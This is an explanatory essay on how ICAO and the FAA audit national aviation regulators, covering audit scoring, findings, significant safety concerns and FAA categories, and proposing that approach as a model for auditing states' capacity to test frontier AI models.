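# Aviation safety oversight audits as a model for auditing states' AI testing capacity

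## Why aviation inspects governments as well as airlines

International civil aviation has two layers of safety inspection. Each country's civil aviation authority licenses and inspects the airlines, aircraft, crews and airports under its jurisdiction. Other inspectors visit the authority to check whether it does this properly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, audits its member states through the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a separate programme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA), for countries whose airlines serve the United States or want to. Governments now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence, because a few states have begun to test the most capable models and the others must decide how far to trust the results.

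Biman Bangladesh Airlines has notified the US Department of Transportation that it plans to fly from Dhaka to New York five times a week via Izmir, Turkey, using Boeing 787-9s, FlightGlobal reported. But the FAA places Bangladesh in Category 2, the rating for countries whose safety oversight falls short of ICAO standards, and airlines from those countries may not open US routes with their own aircraft. The rating applies to Bangladesh's regulator, so the FAA can impose it without finding anything wrong with Biman's 787s. The chairman of Bangladesh's civil aviation authority told reporters that direct flights were unlikely before 2028 because the country must first go through two ICAO audits and then win the higher rating, according to The New Nation. Kazakhstan's Air Astana is waiting on the same kind of decision. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System*,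 reported that FAA staff had spent five days assessing the national system.

American inspectors could not realistically check every foreign aircraft when it lands instead of assessing the regulator responsible for it. *Aviation Safety* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes the situation in the years when the FAA programme began. About 300 foreign airlines from 94 countries held US licences, and those with large aircraft made some 900 flights a day to and from US cities. The FAA assigned about 2 percent of its roughly 2,500 field inspectors, or around fifty people, to foreign airlines.

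Staffing was only part of the difficulty. In a routine ramp check, inspectors mainly read the aircraft's markings, the pilots' licences and the airworthiness certificate. The airline's home authority, or another foreign authority, had usually issued the licences and certificate, so they were only as reliable as that authority's own inspections. Pilots take their proficiency checks and mechanics do most of their work in the home country, where ramp inspectors cannot see them. Inspectors could also examine flight controls, fuel systems or fire protection, but FAA officials regarded this as the home government's job and worried that other governments would retaliate against American airlines.

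### The Chicago Convention's division of work

The legal basis for this reliance is the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which representatives of 52 countries negotiated in Chicago in 1944. The convention (FCDO 1953) divides the work between ICAO and the states. Under Article 37, ICAO adopts international standards and recommended practices (SARPs) on matters such as crew licensing, airworthiness and air traffic control, and publishes them as annexes to the convention. Under Articles 31 and 32, the state that registers an aircraft issues or validates its airworthiness certificate and its crew's licences. Article 33 obliges every other member state to recognise those documents, provided that the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" that ICAO has set.

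Without a rule of this kind, an aircraft crossing five borders might need five sets of papers. But read literally, the condition concerns a state's *requirements*, so a government could copy ICAO's standards into its law, employ no inspectors, and still issue certificates that appear to qualify.

Article 33 also leaves out the air operator certificate, with which a state authorises a firm to carry passengers or cargo commercially. ICAO later filled this gap in Annex 6, on aircraft operations, which requires states to recognise one another's operator certificates on similar terms. Ratajczyk (2014) points out, in a doctoral thesis on shared regulators titled *Regional aviation safety organisations*, that a duty in an annex carries less legal weight than one in the convention, since states may opt out of annex standards. Many governments therefore also write the recognition rule into their bilateral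 air services agreements.

Article 38 lets a state opt out of a standard. A state that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that will not adopt the change has 60 days to give notice. ICAO's governing body, the Council, must then inform all other states. The state that files a difference is freed from the standard, but other states do not have to accept the result. France, which kept to ICAO's age limit of sixty for pilots, sometimes refused its airspace to British operators with an older pilot on board. Articles 39 and 40 apply the same principle to individual aircraft and licence holders. If one fell short of a standard, its certificate or licence must list the shortfall, and the aircraft or person may then fly internationally only with the permission of the states entered.

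This leniency was meant to widen membership. The 1919 Paris Convention, the predecessor treaty, had legally binding technical annexes and unequal voting power, and both the United States and the Soviet Union stayed out of it. The Chicago drafters accepted looser obligations, and by 2014 the convention had 191 parties. But the arrangement works only if governments know where they depart from ICAO's standards and report those differences honestly. According to Ratajczyk, more than 70 percent of member states had no mechanism for identifying and notifying differences at the end of 2013. Ratajczyk also reports that in ICAO's audits of 165 states between 2005 and 2010, states had properly completed only 49 percent of the entries on the checklists that ask how national rules compare with ICAO's. Other states are legally entitled to assume that a state complies if it reports no differences, but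 often nobody had checked.

### How the United States stopped taking certificates on trust

Until 1991 the US Department of Transportation treated a licence from an airline's home government as evidence that the airline could fly safely. According to GAO, this amounted to assuming that every signatory complied with the convention. At a congressional hearing in June 1991 the FAA announced that it would start examining foreign authorities, because not all of them actively monitored their airlines. It began its first assessments that August. By November 1992 its staff had visited 15 countries and found that nine did not meet international standards. Their authorities lacked basics such as operations or airworthiness inspectors, aviation regulations or guidance, or anyone technically able to certify and supervise an airline. The department stopped approving new airlines from those countries.

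The FAA traces the programme back to a crash. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* (2016), the internal order that governs IASA, attributes the idea to "a major foreign carrier accident" in New York in 1990. The version it replaced, FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program* of December 2001, gives the year as 1991, which looks like a slip that the agency later corrected. Neither order names the flight, but the 1990 date fits the crash of Avianca Flight 52, a Colombian airliner that ran out of fuel near Kennedy airport that January. Both orders then describe visits to 12 countries, a trial period, and a formal policy published on 24 August 1992, a year after inspectors first travelled. The accident may well have prompted the programme, but the findings from the visits were a stronger argument for keeping it. When the FAA began publishing its results in 1994,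 it reported deficiencies at two-thirds of the authorities it had first assessed. Federal Register (2022), a later notice on IASA, repeats that figure.

GAO also found that the host country was a weak substitute for a home regulator. In January 1992 Canada suspended the Boeing 727 flights of the Mexican airline TAESA because it judged them an immediate threat to safety, and it told the FAA. The FAA office responsible for TAESA took two and a half months to warn the other field offices whose airports TAESA used. Between February and April TAESA had four serious safety problems in the United States, including a take-off that barely cleared the treetops. Airlines that already held US licences also kept flying when their home authority failed its assessment. The FAA reasoned that they had established safety records, and promised more inspections without specifying what kind or how often.

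### From voluntary assessments to mandatory audits

The American programme covered only countries with an interest in the US market, and one government ran it. ICAO moved more slowly toward checking every state. In 1992 its Assembly, where all member states vote, passed a resolution noting that some states might struggle to carry out their oversight duties and calling on the others to help with money and expertise. ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* traces the audit programme to that resolution. Three years later, several states complained that ICAO had no means of ensuring that governments met these duties. In response, ICAO launched voluntary assessments in 1996, funded by voluntary contributions. They covered Annexes 1, 6 and 8, on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and ICAO shared the results only with the state concerned.

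According to ICAO's *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*, 67 assessments in two years confirmed "a safety oversight problem worldwide". Assad Kotaite, then president of the ICAO Council, told the journalist Graham Warwick that some 85 states had asked for an assessment. He thought governments lacked information, money or national legislation, rather than the political will to follow the standards. The American findings of missing inspectors and regulations are consistent with that. But Kotaite was describing states that had volunteered, fewer than half of the membership, and a voluntary scheme provides very little evidence about the will of governments that never apply.

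The heads of national aviation authorities met in Montréal in November 1997 and recommended a mandatory audit programme, along with 37 other measures. ICAO would fund the programme from its regular budget, and every state would have to take part under the same criteria and method. Each government had to sign a standard memorandum of understanding that it could not alter, so none could negotiate a gentler audit. The Assembly approved compulsory audits on 2 October 1998, and they began on 1 January 1999. FlightGlobal reported that members attached a condition that the audits be used only for safety, to prevent commercial exploitation. The worry is understandable, since a bad audit of a government can shut its airlines out of a market where foreign competitors remain.

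The American programme continued alongside USOAP. Ratajczyk notes that both aim to verify that states comply with ICAO requirements, and counts this overlap among the system's inefficiencies. The audits also did not restore the old presumption of compliance. By 2006 ICAO was advising that states "cannot reasonably assume without verification" that another state meets Article 33's condition.

### Products, firms and regulators

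Aviation inspectors examine the aircraft (the product), the airline (the firm) and the civil aviation authority (the regulator), and a favourable finding on one does not carry over to the others. An airworthiness certificate covers a particular aircraft, while an operator certificate covers an airline's organisation, procedures and people. Writers on AI governance use the term *jurisdictional certification* for certifying that a state regulates adequately, as opposed to certifying a firm or a product.

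An audit of a regulator largely examines laws, staff, procedures and files. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* describes a visit of about a week by a team with at least one expert each in operations, maintenance and aviation law. The team works through a checklist with local officials and looks at a representative sample of records. It can establish that the country has the legal power to ground an airline and employs qualified inspectors, and that the sampled files contain evidence of inspections and of follow-up on problems. From this it can judge whether the authority is *able* to catch an unsafe operator.

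An assessment of a government's oversight cannot establish whether a particular aircraft is safe. In one case described by GAO, FAA inspectors learned of grave defects in aircraft belonging to three foreign airlines, including severe corrosion, cracked parts and missing rivet heads. About 18 months after the warning about one of these airlines, the FAA assessed its home government and found that it met international standards. The country's aviation authority may have improved in the meantime, or a sound authority may have missed a bad aircraft, and the assessment could not determine which. Conversely, an airline under a deficient regulator may be well run, and the FAA relied on that possibility when it let licensed carriers keep flying.

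Audit findings also become outdated. The FAA considers its IASA information unreliable two years after an assessment unless it has continuing safety dealings with the authority concerned, such as supervising that country's flights to the United States. A rating also covers only services to and from the United States and flights on which a foreign airline carries a US airline's code. The agency conceded in its 2022 notice that its earlier definitions had given the public a mistaken impression of how much it supervised.

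### The same problem in AI testing

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, with abilities that could endanger public safety. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer, so its developer cannot list in advance everything that people will do with it. Governments' concerns include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and behaviour that operators cannot control. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them.

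Model evaluation is testing what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Testers might record how far it gets in breaking into a series of computer networks, for example, or try to talk it past its safeguards. The outcome depends heavily on the testers. If they lack time, expertise, suitable tools or sufficient access to the model, they may fail to draw out an ability it has, and a report of "no dangerous capability found" may reflect a weak test.

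Some governments have set up bodies to test AI models, often called AI safety or security institutes. What these bodies can do depends on the state's *testing capacity*, meaning its legal power, staff, tools, security and model access for evaluating frontier models and acting on the results. Of the three things inspected in aviation, the product roughly corresponds to the AI model, the firm to its developer, and the civil aviation authority to the state testing body. However, many of these bodies can only test models and have no power to license or forbid anything.

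Most countries will not be able to examine every frontier model their citizens use, just as the FAA could not take apart every foreign airliner. They might instead rely on another state's AI test results, as they rely on its airworthiness certificates. Under Article 33, that reliance requires an agreed minimum standard and an identifiable state that answers for the certificate, and the history since 1990 suggests also checking whether that state does the work. Aircraft have a state of registry but AI models do not, and several governments may test the same model, or none may.

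## How ICAO audits and scores a state's safety oversight

ICAO audits a state's safety oversight against eight *critical elements*, which it regards as the building blocks of any national oversight system. They appear in Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, on safety management, and in ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024.

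| Critical element | What the state must have or do | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that gives the authority its powers | The law lets inspectors enter an airline's hangar and read its maintenance records |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed rules that follow ICAO's annexes | A regulation limits how long air traffic controllers may work without rest |
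| 3. State system and functions | An authority with defined duties, enough staff and enough money | The authority pays well enough to keep inspectors whom airlines would like to hire |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Minimum qualifications and regular training | An airworthiness inspector takes a refresher course and the authority records it |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors | An inspector has a current checklist and a car to reach the airport |
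| 6. Licensing, certification, authorisation and approval | Checks before anyone starts operating | The authority examines a new airline's manuals and crew training before it grants a certificate |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing checks on those who hold a licence or certificate | Inspectors visit the same airline the next year, on a planned schedule |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Making sure that problems get fixed | The airline misses a repair deadline and the authority fines it or suspends its certificate |

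On its website, ICAO calls elements 1 to 5 the "establishment" elements because they cover what a government has to set up, and elements 6 to 8 the "implementation" elements because they cover how it uses what it set up. A state that copied its laws and had no inspectors would score well on elements 1 and 2 and badly on nearly all the others.

### Audit areas and protocol questions

ICAO also divides its audits by subject. The eight traditional areas are legislation, the civil aviation organisation, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services, and aerodromes. Air navigation services include air traffic control, charts, weather information, and search and rescue. ICAO has audited licensing, operations and airworthiness since 1999, and added accident investigation, air navigation and aerodromes in 2005.

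The 2024 edition of the audit questions adds a ninth area, the state safety programme, which is a government's own system for gathering safety data, identifying risks and managing them. ICAO previously assessed these programmes separately, on a maturity scale that did not count towards a state's score, and by the start of 2025 it had done so in only six countries (Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechia, Italy and Singapore). Under the new edition, auditors still give a verdict of satisfactory or not satisfactory, but they are supposed to judge how the programme performs as well as whether it exists. The new edition applies to audits and validations that start after 1 July 2025, but for the ninth area ICAO planned trials of the combined method during 2025 and full use in 2026, according to its Assembly paper *Evolution of the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) Continuous Monitoring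 Approach* (2025).

The basic unit of an audit is the *protocol question*, a standard question that belongs to one critical element and one audit area. The 2020 edition, which auditors used from 2022 to 2024, had 790 questions. Training slides by Manjit Singh, deputy director of ICAO's Asia and Pacific office, include several questions about instrument flight procedures, the published routes and minimum heights that let pilots approach or leave an airport when they cannot see the ground. An error in a procedure can put an aircraft too close to a hill or a mast.

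Question 7.253, as reproduced by Singh in *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, falls under element 6 (approvals) and covers whether the state ensures that flight procedures meet the criteria it has adopted. Question 7.234, under element 7 (surveillance), covers whether the state ensures that instrument flight procedures are reviewed periodically. Question 7.249 is narrower. It covers whether the state ensures that the firm or office that designs the procedures publishes the obstacle clearance altitude or height, which is the lowest at which an aircraft on the approach is still safely above obstacles.

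Each question comes with guidance on evidence. For question 7.234, the auditor first examines the mechanism for reviewing procedures, then samples the records of past reviews to see whether the clearances still hold, and confirms that no more than five years may pass between reviews. The state must therefore prove both that it has a process and that it has used it. ICAO records a deficiency when it cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, so an authority that did the work but kept no records will probably fail the question.

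### One audit from selection to validation

ICAO audited states in fixed cycles until 2010, with the last cycle starting in 2005. After a two-year transition, it launched its *continuous monitoring approach* in January 2013. ICAO now continuously gathers information about all its members and uses it to choose which states to visit and which subjects to examine. Many years can still pass between audits of the same state.

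ICAO selects states to audit once a year. Jackson (2021), in *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process*, a review for ICAO's Office of Internal Oversight, describes how staff compare states by previous score, date of the last audit, earlier postponements, traffic, accidents and general indicators of governance. ICAO's regional offices add what they know through a standard questionnaire. Besides risk, ICAO considers the programme's aim of universal coverage and spreads its visits across the regions. It publishes a provisional plan each June and an updated one in January. By 2025 it had also identified ramp inspection results from the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as possible inputs, which would add some evidence about actual aircraft to the selection.

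To prepare, a state on the list fills in a questionnaire about its aviation activity, compares its rules with ICAO's standards, and marks itself on the protocol questions, uploading evidence to a restricted website called the online framework. ICAO uses this material to decide the scope of the audit and the size of the team. It does not verify the state's answers at that stage, and they do not affect the score.

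The team leader comes from ICAO's headquarters in Montréal. Under the policy that Jackson describes, auditors do not examine their own countries, and regional office staff do not audit states in their region. Most full audits between 2022 and 2024 lasted just under two weeks. Nepal's, for example, ran from 13 to 25 April 2022, and the United States' ran from 10 to 24 July 2024. These audits took about twice as long as the FAA's IASA assessments, but they also covered a much wider subject. Some audits do not cover all eight areas. The average was 4.4 areas in 2016 and 6.8 in 2019.

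One of Singh's training cases describes an unnamed state whose regulations required designers of flight procedures to follow ICAO's criteria, test the procedures in flight for obstacles before publication, and review them at least every five years. The state had also hired a company to carry out reviews. But the auditors found no evidence of the test flights or periodic reviews, and no record that anybody had approved the published procedures, so nobody could be sure that the minimum heights on the charts were right. The regulations were sound, so an audit that checked only the legal texts would have passed the state.

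When evidence is missing in this way, ICAO issues a *finding*. Each finding is based on one protocol question, which ICAO marks "not satisfactory", lowering the state's score. The state receives a draft report and has 45 calendar days to comment.

The state must then write a corrective action plan for each unsatisfactory question. Singh lists six criteria for a good plan, which should be relevant, comprehensive, detailed, specific, realistic, and consistent with the state's other plans. In practice, it has to say who will do what, by when, and with which other bodies. For the missing reviews, a promise to "strengthen oversight of flight procedures" would fail, while a plan that named the office responsible, the first procedures to review and the dates might be accepted. Headquarters judges whether the plan addresses the finding fully, partly or not at all, and the state does the work and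 uploads proof.

A finished plan does not change the score until ICAO validates it. Experts in Montréal can usually check the documents for questions about laws, regulations and written procedures. Questions about what inspectors actually do generally need a visit, which ICAO calls a coordinated validation mission. A state becomes a candidate for one when it has carried out 75 percent of its plans in a technical area and uploaded the evidence. The visiting experts collect evidence and propose a verdict on each question, and headquarters decides. If headquarters accepts the evidence, it marks the question "satisfactory" and the score rises.

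### The effective implementation score

ICAO's headline measure is *effective implementation* (EI), the percentage of applicable questions that a state satisfies:

EI = (satisfactory protocol questions ÷ applicable protocol questions) × 100

ICAO treats questions about overseeing manufacturers as not applicable to a country that does not design or build aircraft, and leaves them out of that country's score. Two states with the same score may therefore have answered different sets of questions.

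Suppose 700 questions apply to a hypothetical state. It satisfies 360 of the 400 on laws, staff and guidance (elements 1 to 5), or 90 percent, but only 130 of the 300 on licensing, surveillance and enforcement (elements 6 to 8), or 43 percent. Its overall EI is 490 out of 700, or 70 percent. A second state that satisfied 280 of the 400 and 210 of the 300 would have the same overall EI but would be much better at supervising airlines.

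The formula also lets states raise their scores through easier improvements. If the first state satisfied its 40 remaining questions on laws, staff and guidance, its overall score would rise to about 76 percent without any additional airline inspections. It would gain as much by satisfying 40 more questions on surveillance and enforcement, which would probably take years of hiring and training. States' actual averages at the end of 2024 fit this pattern, at 78 percent for primary legislation and 57 percent for resolving safety issues.

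Averaging by element instead of by question does not solve this. ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) defined the headline figure, the *lack* of effective implementation, as the average of the eight elements' separate scores. If every element in the hypothetical state scored the same as its group, five elements would score 90 percent for implementation and three would score 43, for an average of 72.5. That is slightly higher than the state's score under the present method.

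ICAO has instead added two narrower scores, as recommended by an expert group that reviewed the programme. The *implementation EI* applies the same formula to elements 6 to 8 only, so the hypothetical state would score 43 percent. The *priority EI* covers only the questions that bear most directly on operational safety. ICAO advises states with a low priority EI to deal with those weaknesses urgently because they can indicate an elevated risk of a significant safety concern, the programme's most serious finding. Of the six air navigation questions that Singh reproduces, five are priority questions, including the three quoted above. The sixth, on whether designers keep their documentation, counts as much toward the overall score as the question on checking approach paths for obstacles.

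Jackson found that attention to the overall score had turned it into a target and a way to compare countries and regions, which could make governments reluctant to accept an audit that might lower it. Separate scores make it harder for a state to hide weak enforcement behind good legislation, though they do not remove the incentive to avoid audits.

Even the implementation score measures inspection largely through paperwork, because elements 6, 7 and 8 all call for documented processes. ICAO reports that authorities in air navigation often draft their technical guidance to mirror the protocol questions, although inspectors need instructions on what to verify, how to verify it and how to record the result. Such guidance may help a state in its audit but be of little use to inspectors at an airport.

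### Significant safety concerns

Most findings lead to a plan and take a long time to resolve, but ICAO has a faster procedure, which its Council approved in 2006, for cases it considers dangerous. Such a case, called a *significant safety concern*, arises when a state lets the holder of an approval keep using it even though the holder does not meet the minimum requirements of the state and of ICAO's standards, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation.

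An audit team may identify such a case during a visit, or ICAO may do so at any other time from the information it collects. ICAO can also send a *mandatory information request*, which the state has agreed in its memorandum of understanding to answer. A late or incomplete reply can itself lead to a finding or, where appropriate, a significant safety concern.

The team leader tells the state about the problem as soon as the team discovers it, so that the authority can start correcting it. A committee at ICAO then reviews the evidence and has 15 days to confirm or dismiss the concern. If the committee confirms it, ICAO notifies the state, which has 15 days to respond with evidence and any immediate action it has taken. If the committee is satisfied, ICAO closes the matter with a letter; if not, ICAO publishes the concern to all member states on the online framework and in an electronic bulletin.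 The concern goes on ICAO's public website only if it is still unresolved after 90 days. This delay gives the government a strong reason to act quickly, but it also means that passengers may learn of a serious weakness well after foreign regulators do.

When Singh gave the presentation, most of the unresolved concerns were in air navigation services. In one case, a state required flight checks of its radio navigation aids every six or twelve months, depending on the type, but nobody had calibrated the aids at two airports since 2019. The authorities had also put a new radio beacon into service at an international airport without a flight check. ICAO recommended that the state suspend the use of all navigation aids for international flights until it had checked them. In another case, a foreign airline had designed an airport's approach procedures in 2013 using criteria other than ICAO's. The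 airline strongly advised the authority to survey the obstacles around the airport, but the state published the procedures and never did the survey.

ICAO tells the public that a significant safety concern "does not necessarily indicate a particular safety deficiency" and that its audits do not cover airlines or other companies. That is true of the programme as a whole, and it is a fair warning against treating every carrier from the country as unsafe. But it is hard to reconcile with the definition of a significant safety concern, which requires an *immediate* risk, such as an unchecked approach path that pilots follow down through cloud. The two are consistent if a concern is understood as a judgment that the state has lost control of a specific hazard, whether or not that hazard has yet hurt anyone.

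To clear a concern, the state updates its plan and its self-assessment and tells ICAO that it has solved the problem. ICAO may send a validation mission to confirm this. Once the committee is satisfied, ICAO immediately removes the concern from both websites and announces the resolution in its bulletin. Few countries avoid this scrutiny because of their size or reputation. Thailand received a concern after an audit, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. The July 2024 audit of the United States produced none, according to FAA managers at an internal meeting reviewed by The Air Current.

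### What the public sees

ICAO kept its first assessments in the 1990s confidential and made later results public in stages. By mid-2008 all member states had agreed to let ICAO post results from the 2005–2010 audit cycle on a public website (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Each state could release either its full report or a one-page chart of how far it had implemented the elements. Readers could compare countries by their charts but could not always find out the reasons for a poor result.

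The public can consult an interactive page of audit results, the list of significant safety concerns that have passed the 90-day mark, and a report every three years with global and regional averages. On the online framework, member states can also read the final reports, the findings question by question, the evidence that auditors reviewed, and a profile of each state with its overall, priority and implementation scores. They can see which audits a government has postponed, and ICAO's activity plan, available only to them, gives the reasons. ICAO's *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) describes a second site, iSTARS, which has less audit data but lets officials without access to the framework compare a state's results with regional and global averages.

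Under procedures that ICAO drafted for its 2025 Assembly, a state's self-assessment, supporting evidence, activity questionnaire and corrective action plans are visible only to that state and ICAO, unless the state agrees to release them. However, all member states can read corrective action plans that deal with an unresolved significant safety concern. A government is more likely to admit a weakness in its self-assessment if its competitors will not see the admission. Regulators deciding whether to trust another state's certificates can still get the audit findings, which are the information they need most.

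### Auditors, money and the age of the scores

At the end of 2024 ICAO had 114 auditors for its 193 member states, compared with 116 auditors and other experts in March 2021. Only 14 could audit accident investigation, up from nine in 2021, and 34 of the 114 were 60 or older. In 2021 many auditors worked for national aviation authorities, which lent them to ICAO for individual missions, and all had to take part in at least one activity every 18 months to stay current. Another 70 candidates needed only on-the-job training to qualify, but they could complete it only on missions, which had been suspended during the pandemic.

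ICAO counts almost 100 activities between 2022 and 2024, but that figure seems to include 14 workshops, and the report lists only 80 audits, validations and information requests. Of these, 36 were ordinary audits, or 12 a year. At that pace, ICAO would need about 16 years to audit every member state once.

By the end of 2024, 159 states had received at least one activity since the move to continuous monitoring, and 34 had received none. ICAO had audited 187 states at some point since 1999. It estimates that these states account for 99 percent of international air traffic, so the gaps in coverage matter less to the average passenger than one might expect from the number of countries. The six states it had never audited were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Jackson attributed the six missing audits of 2021 to security, which is plausible for Somalia, South Sudan or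 Yemen but not for small island states such as Tuvalu. ICAO can also audit a country from documents alone if it has very little aviation or is too dangerous to visit. Afghanistan and Iraq have had such audits, which do not produce a score.

The more serious problem is that old results remain in use. Jackson found that, as of 2021, the last activity of any kind was more than ten years old in 11 percent of states and between five and ten years old in another 23 percent. Jackson concluded that this called into question the accuracy and reliability of those states' scores. The FAA normally limits the use of its own findings to two years.

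A recently updated score may still be partly out of date, because it can combine answers from different years. A validation mission re-examines only the questions that a state failed before. It can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but it cannot show that the inspectors who earned a "satisfactory" eight years ago have since retired. Governments find validations easier to accept than full audits, which do detect such changes and can lower the score. Among states that ICAO audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, the latest audit lowered the score in 39 cases, by an average of 15 points, and raised it in 50.

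Jackson's overall verdict was a mild "some improvement needed", and Jackson found the procedures well designed and effectively carried out. But in June 2021 there was a backlog of 36,407 open corrective action plans, an average of nearly 190 per member state. ICAO had never assessed 6,250 of them, and states had changed another 15,110 since ICAO looked at them, so ICAO had no current assessment of well over half. States considered 11,097 plans complete. Regional offices told Jackson that some governments were frustrated because they had done the work and their scores had not changed, and Jackson warned that they might lose the motivation to do more.

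Validation missions also had a conflict of interest. ICAO's regional offices help states correct their deficiencies and have targets for raising the scores in their regions, and some of their staff serve on the missions. In two of the three missions that Jackson sampled, a team member came from the office responsible for the state under review. Headquarters makes the final decision, which limits the problem, and ICAO adopted a formal policy on conflicts of interest in April 2021. But headquarters depends on the evidence the team collects, and an expert with a regional target to meet has an incentive to be lenient.

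Audits are compulsory, but ICAO needs the host state's cooperation to carry them out, and states can postpone them. Ten activities were postponed at governments' request in 2022–2024, which ICAO described as a significant increase. A late postponement wastes staff time and training places, and ICAO often cannot send the team elsewhere because another state would need months to prepare. Its current rules ask for at least 120 days' notice and invite states that give less to repay the costs, except in exceptional circumstances. If a government keeps postponing an audit, ICAO can escalate to a mandatory information request and then, if appropriate, to a significant safety concern.

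Many of these limits come from how the programme is funded. From 2017 to 2019, ICAO's regular budget covered only 65 percent of the programme's non-staff costs. The rest came from unspent funds carried over and from commercial income, neither of which ICAO could count on in later years. The regular budget paid nothing towards maintaining the online framework on which continuous monitoring depends. Several key experts were on loan from member states and left after two or three years, taking their knowledge with them.

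ICAO accepted all of Jackson's recommendations and has carried out some of them. It introduced the separate scores, issued a new manual in 2023 and started a preparation course for auditors, which 81 people had completed by the end of 2024. The global average score has since risen slightly to 69 percent, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Fewer air accidents in 2025, fatalities rise on catastrophic crashes*. ICAO is still short of staff. In its 2025 Assembly paper, it wrote that experienced people were retiring, that a budget with no nominal growth limited recruitment, and that the programme would struggle with its expected workload. It proposed to spend 15 percent more on staff for 2026 to 2028, if it could find the money, and the accompanying draft resolution urged states and donors to contribute voluntarily.

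## How the United States and the European Union restrict airlines after poor oversight

ICAO can lower a state's score or publish a warning about it, but it cannot stop aircraft from landing, as individual governments can. Under Article 6 of the Chicago Convention, an airline may run scheduled flights to another country only with that country's permission. The United States' standard air transport agreement lets either side limit or withdraw this permission if the other fails to maintain safety standards. The United States and the European Union have each built a standing programme on this power. The FAA rates countries, and a poor rating limits all of a country's airlines. The European Commission bans individual airlines, and sometimes every airline that a country has certified.

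### An IASA assessment from application to rating

An airline that wants to fly to the United States, or to carry a US airline's code on its flights, applies to the Department of Transportation. The department then asks the FAA whether the airline's home authority can certify and supervise it. If the country has no rating, the FAA assesses the authority. The FAA prefers to wait for an application before assessing a country because countries have often asked for a rating before they had an airline, or before the airline had an aircraft suitable for the route.

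The FAA decides when to reassess a country that already has a rating, using the method it set out in the Federal Register notice of September 2022. At least once a year, and whenever new safety information arrives, its staff rank the rated countries by risk. They consider how much US service each country's airlines have or want, how long ago the country was last assessed, and whether problems identified by its own authority remain unsolved. They also use complaints, the results of American and foreign ramp inspections, and ICAO's audit findings. They give limited weight to ICAO findings more than two years old, and many of ICAO's scores are much older than that, so ICAO's audits are often of little use to them.

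Congress wrote the assessments into law in May 2024. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the FAA must regularly assess every country whose airlines fly to the United States, carry a US airline's code, or want to do either, and it may assess any other country it thinks appropriate.

The assessment covers Annexes 1, 6 and 8 (licensing, operations and airworthiness), as ICAO's first voluntary assessments did. It leaves out airports, air traffic management and aviation security, according to the FAA's overview of the procedure, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. A state could therefore hold the top US rating while ICAO had an open safety concern about its air navigation services, as in Singh's cases.

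Before the visit, the FAA invites the foreign authority to fill in the inspectors' checklist, which groups the international standards under ICAO's eight critical elements. This is optional, but an authority that skips it starts the week of interviews and record checks at a disadvantage. The FAA does not always need to visit, because it may use other reliable information about an authority to supplement the assessment or replace it entirely.

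The team then writes a detailed report, which the FAA sends to the foreign authority and to other US officials. If there are no findings, the country gets Category 1. If there are any, the FAA asks for *final discussions*, which the 2024 law requires it to do within 90 days of notifying the country. At this meeting, the foreign authority presents evidence of what it has fixed since the visit. Officials from both sides go through the findings, mark each one open or closed, and sign a record. If any finding is still open, the FAA informs the Secretaries of Transportation and State, assigns Category 2, recommends what the country must do to comply, and publishes the country's name.

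Costa Rica, which had held a Category 1 rating since 1996, went through this sequence in about seven months. FAA inspectors visited in October 2018, officials discussed the results in February 2019, and the FAA announced a Category 2 rating on 13 May, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *FAA Downgrades Costa Rica’s IASA Rating* (2019).

The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists five deficiencies that lead to Category 2:

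- The country lacks the laws or regulations it needs to certify and supervise airlines to international standards.
- Its authority lacks the expertise, resources or organisation to do this work.
- The authority's technical staff do not have adequate training and qualifications.
- Its inspectors do not have adequate guidance for enforcing the standards.
- Its records of certification are insufficient, and its continuing surveillance of airlines is inadequate.

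Any one of the five deficiencies puts a country in Category 2. To reach Category 1, a country must meet the standards on each of the eight critical elements, so excellent legislation cannot make up for weak surveillance. In ICAO's overall score, it can. But a rating with only two categories gives very little information. A country with one unresolved finding about inspector training gets the same Category 2 rating as a country with hardly any functioning authority. The FAA originally used three categories (acceptable, conditional and unacceptable), but in 2000 it merged the lowest into Category 2.

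To regain Category 1, a country asks for a reassessment. It can show that it is ready by providing a corrective action plan and proof of the work done. The FAA will help a foreign authority carry out its plan, but only under an agreement between the two governments.

### What Category 2 allows and forbids

The consequences depend on whether a country's airlines were flying to the United States when the FAA assessed it.

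| | Airlines already serving the United States | Airlines not yet serving the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with their own aircraft | May continue at the existing level, with closer FAA inspection | May not start |
| New routes, extra flights or other changes | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Flights with aircraft and crew hired from another airline | Allowed for new services, if the other airline is from the United States or from a Category 1 country and has US permission to fly there | Allowed on the same terms |
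| New codeshares with US airlines | Not allowed | Not allowed |

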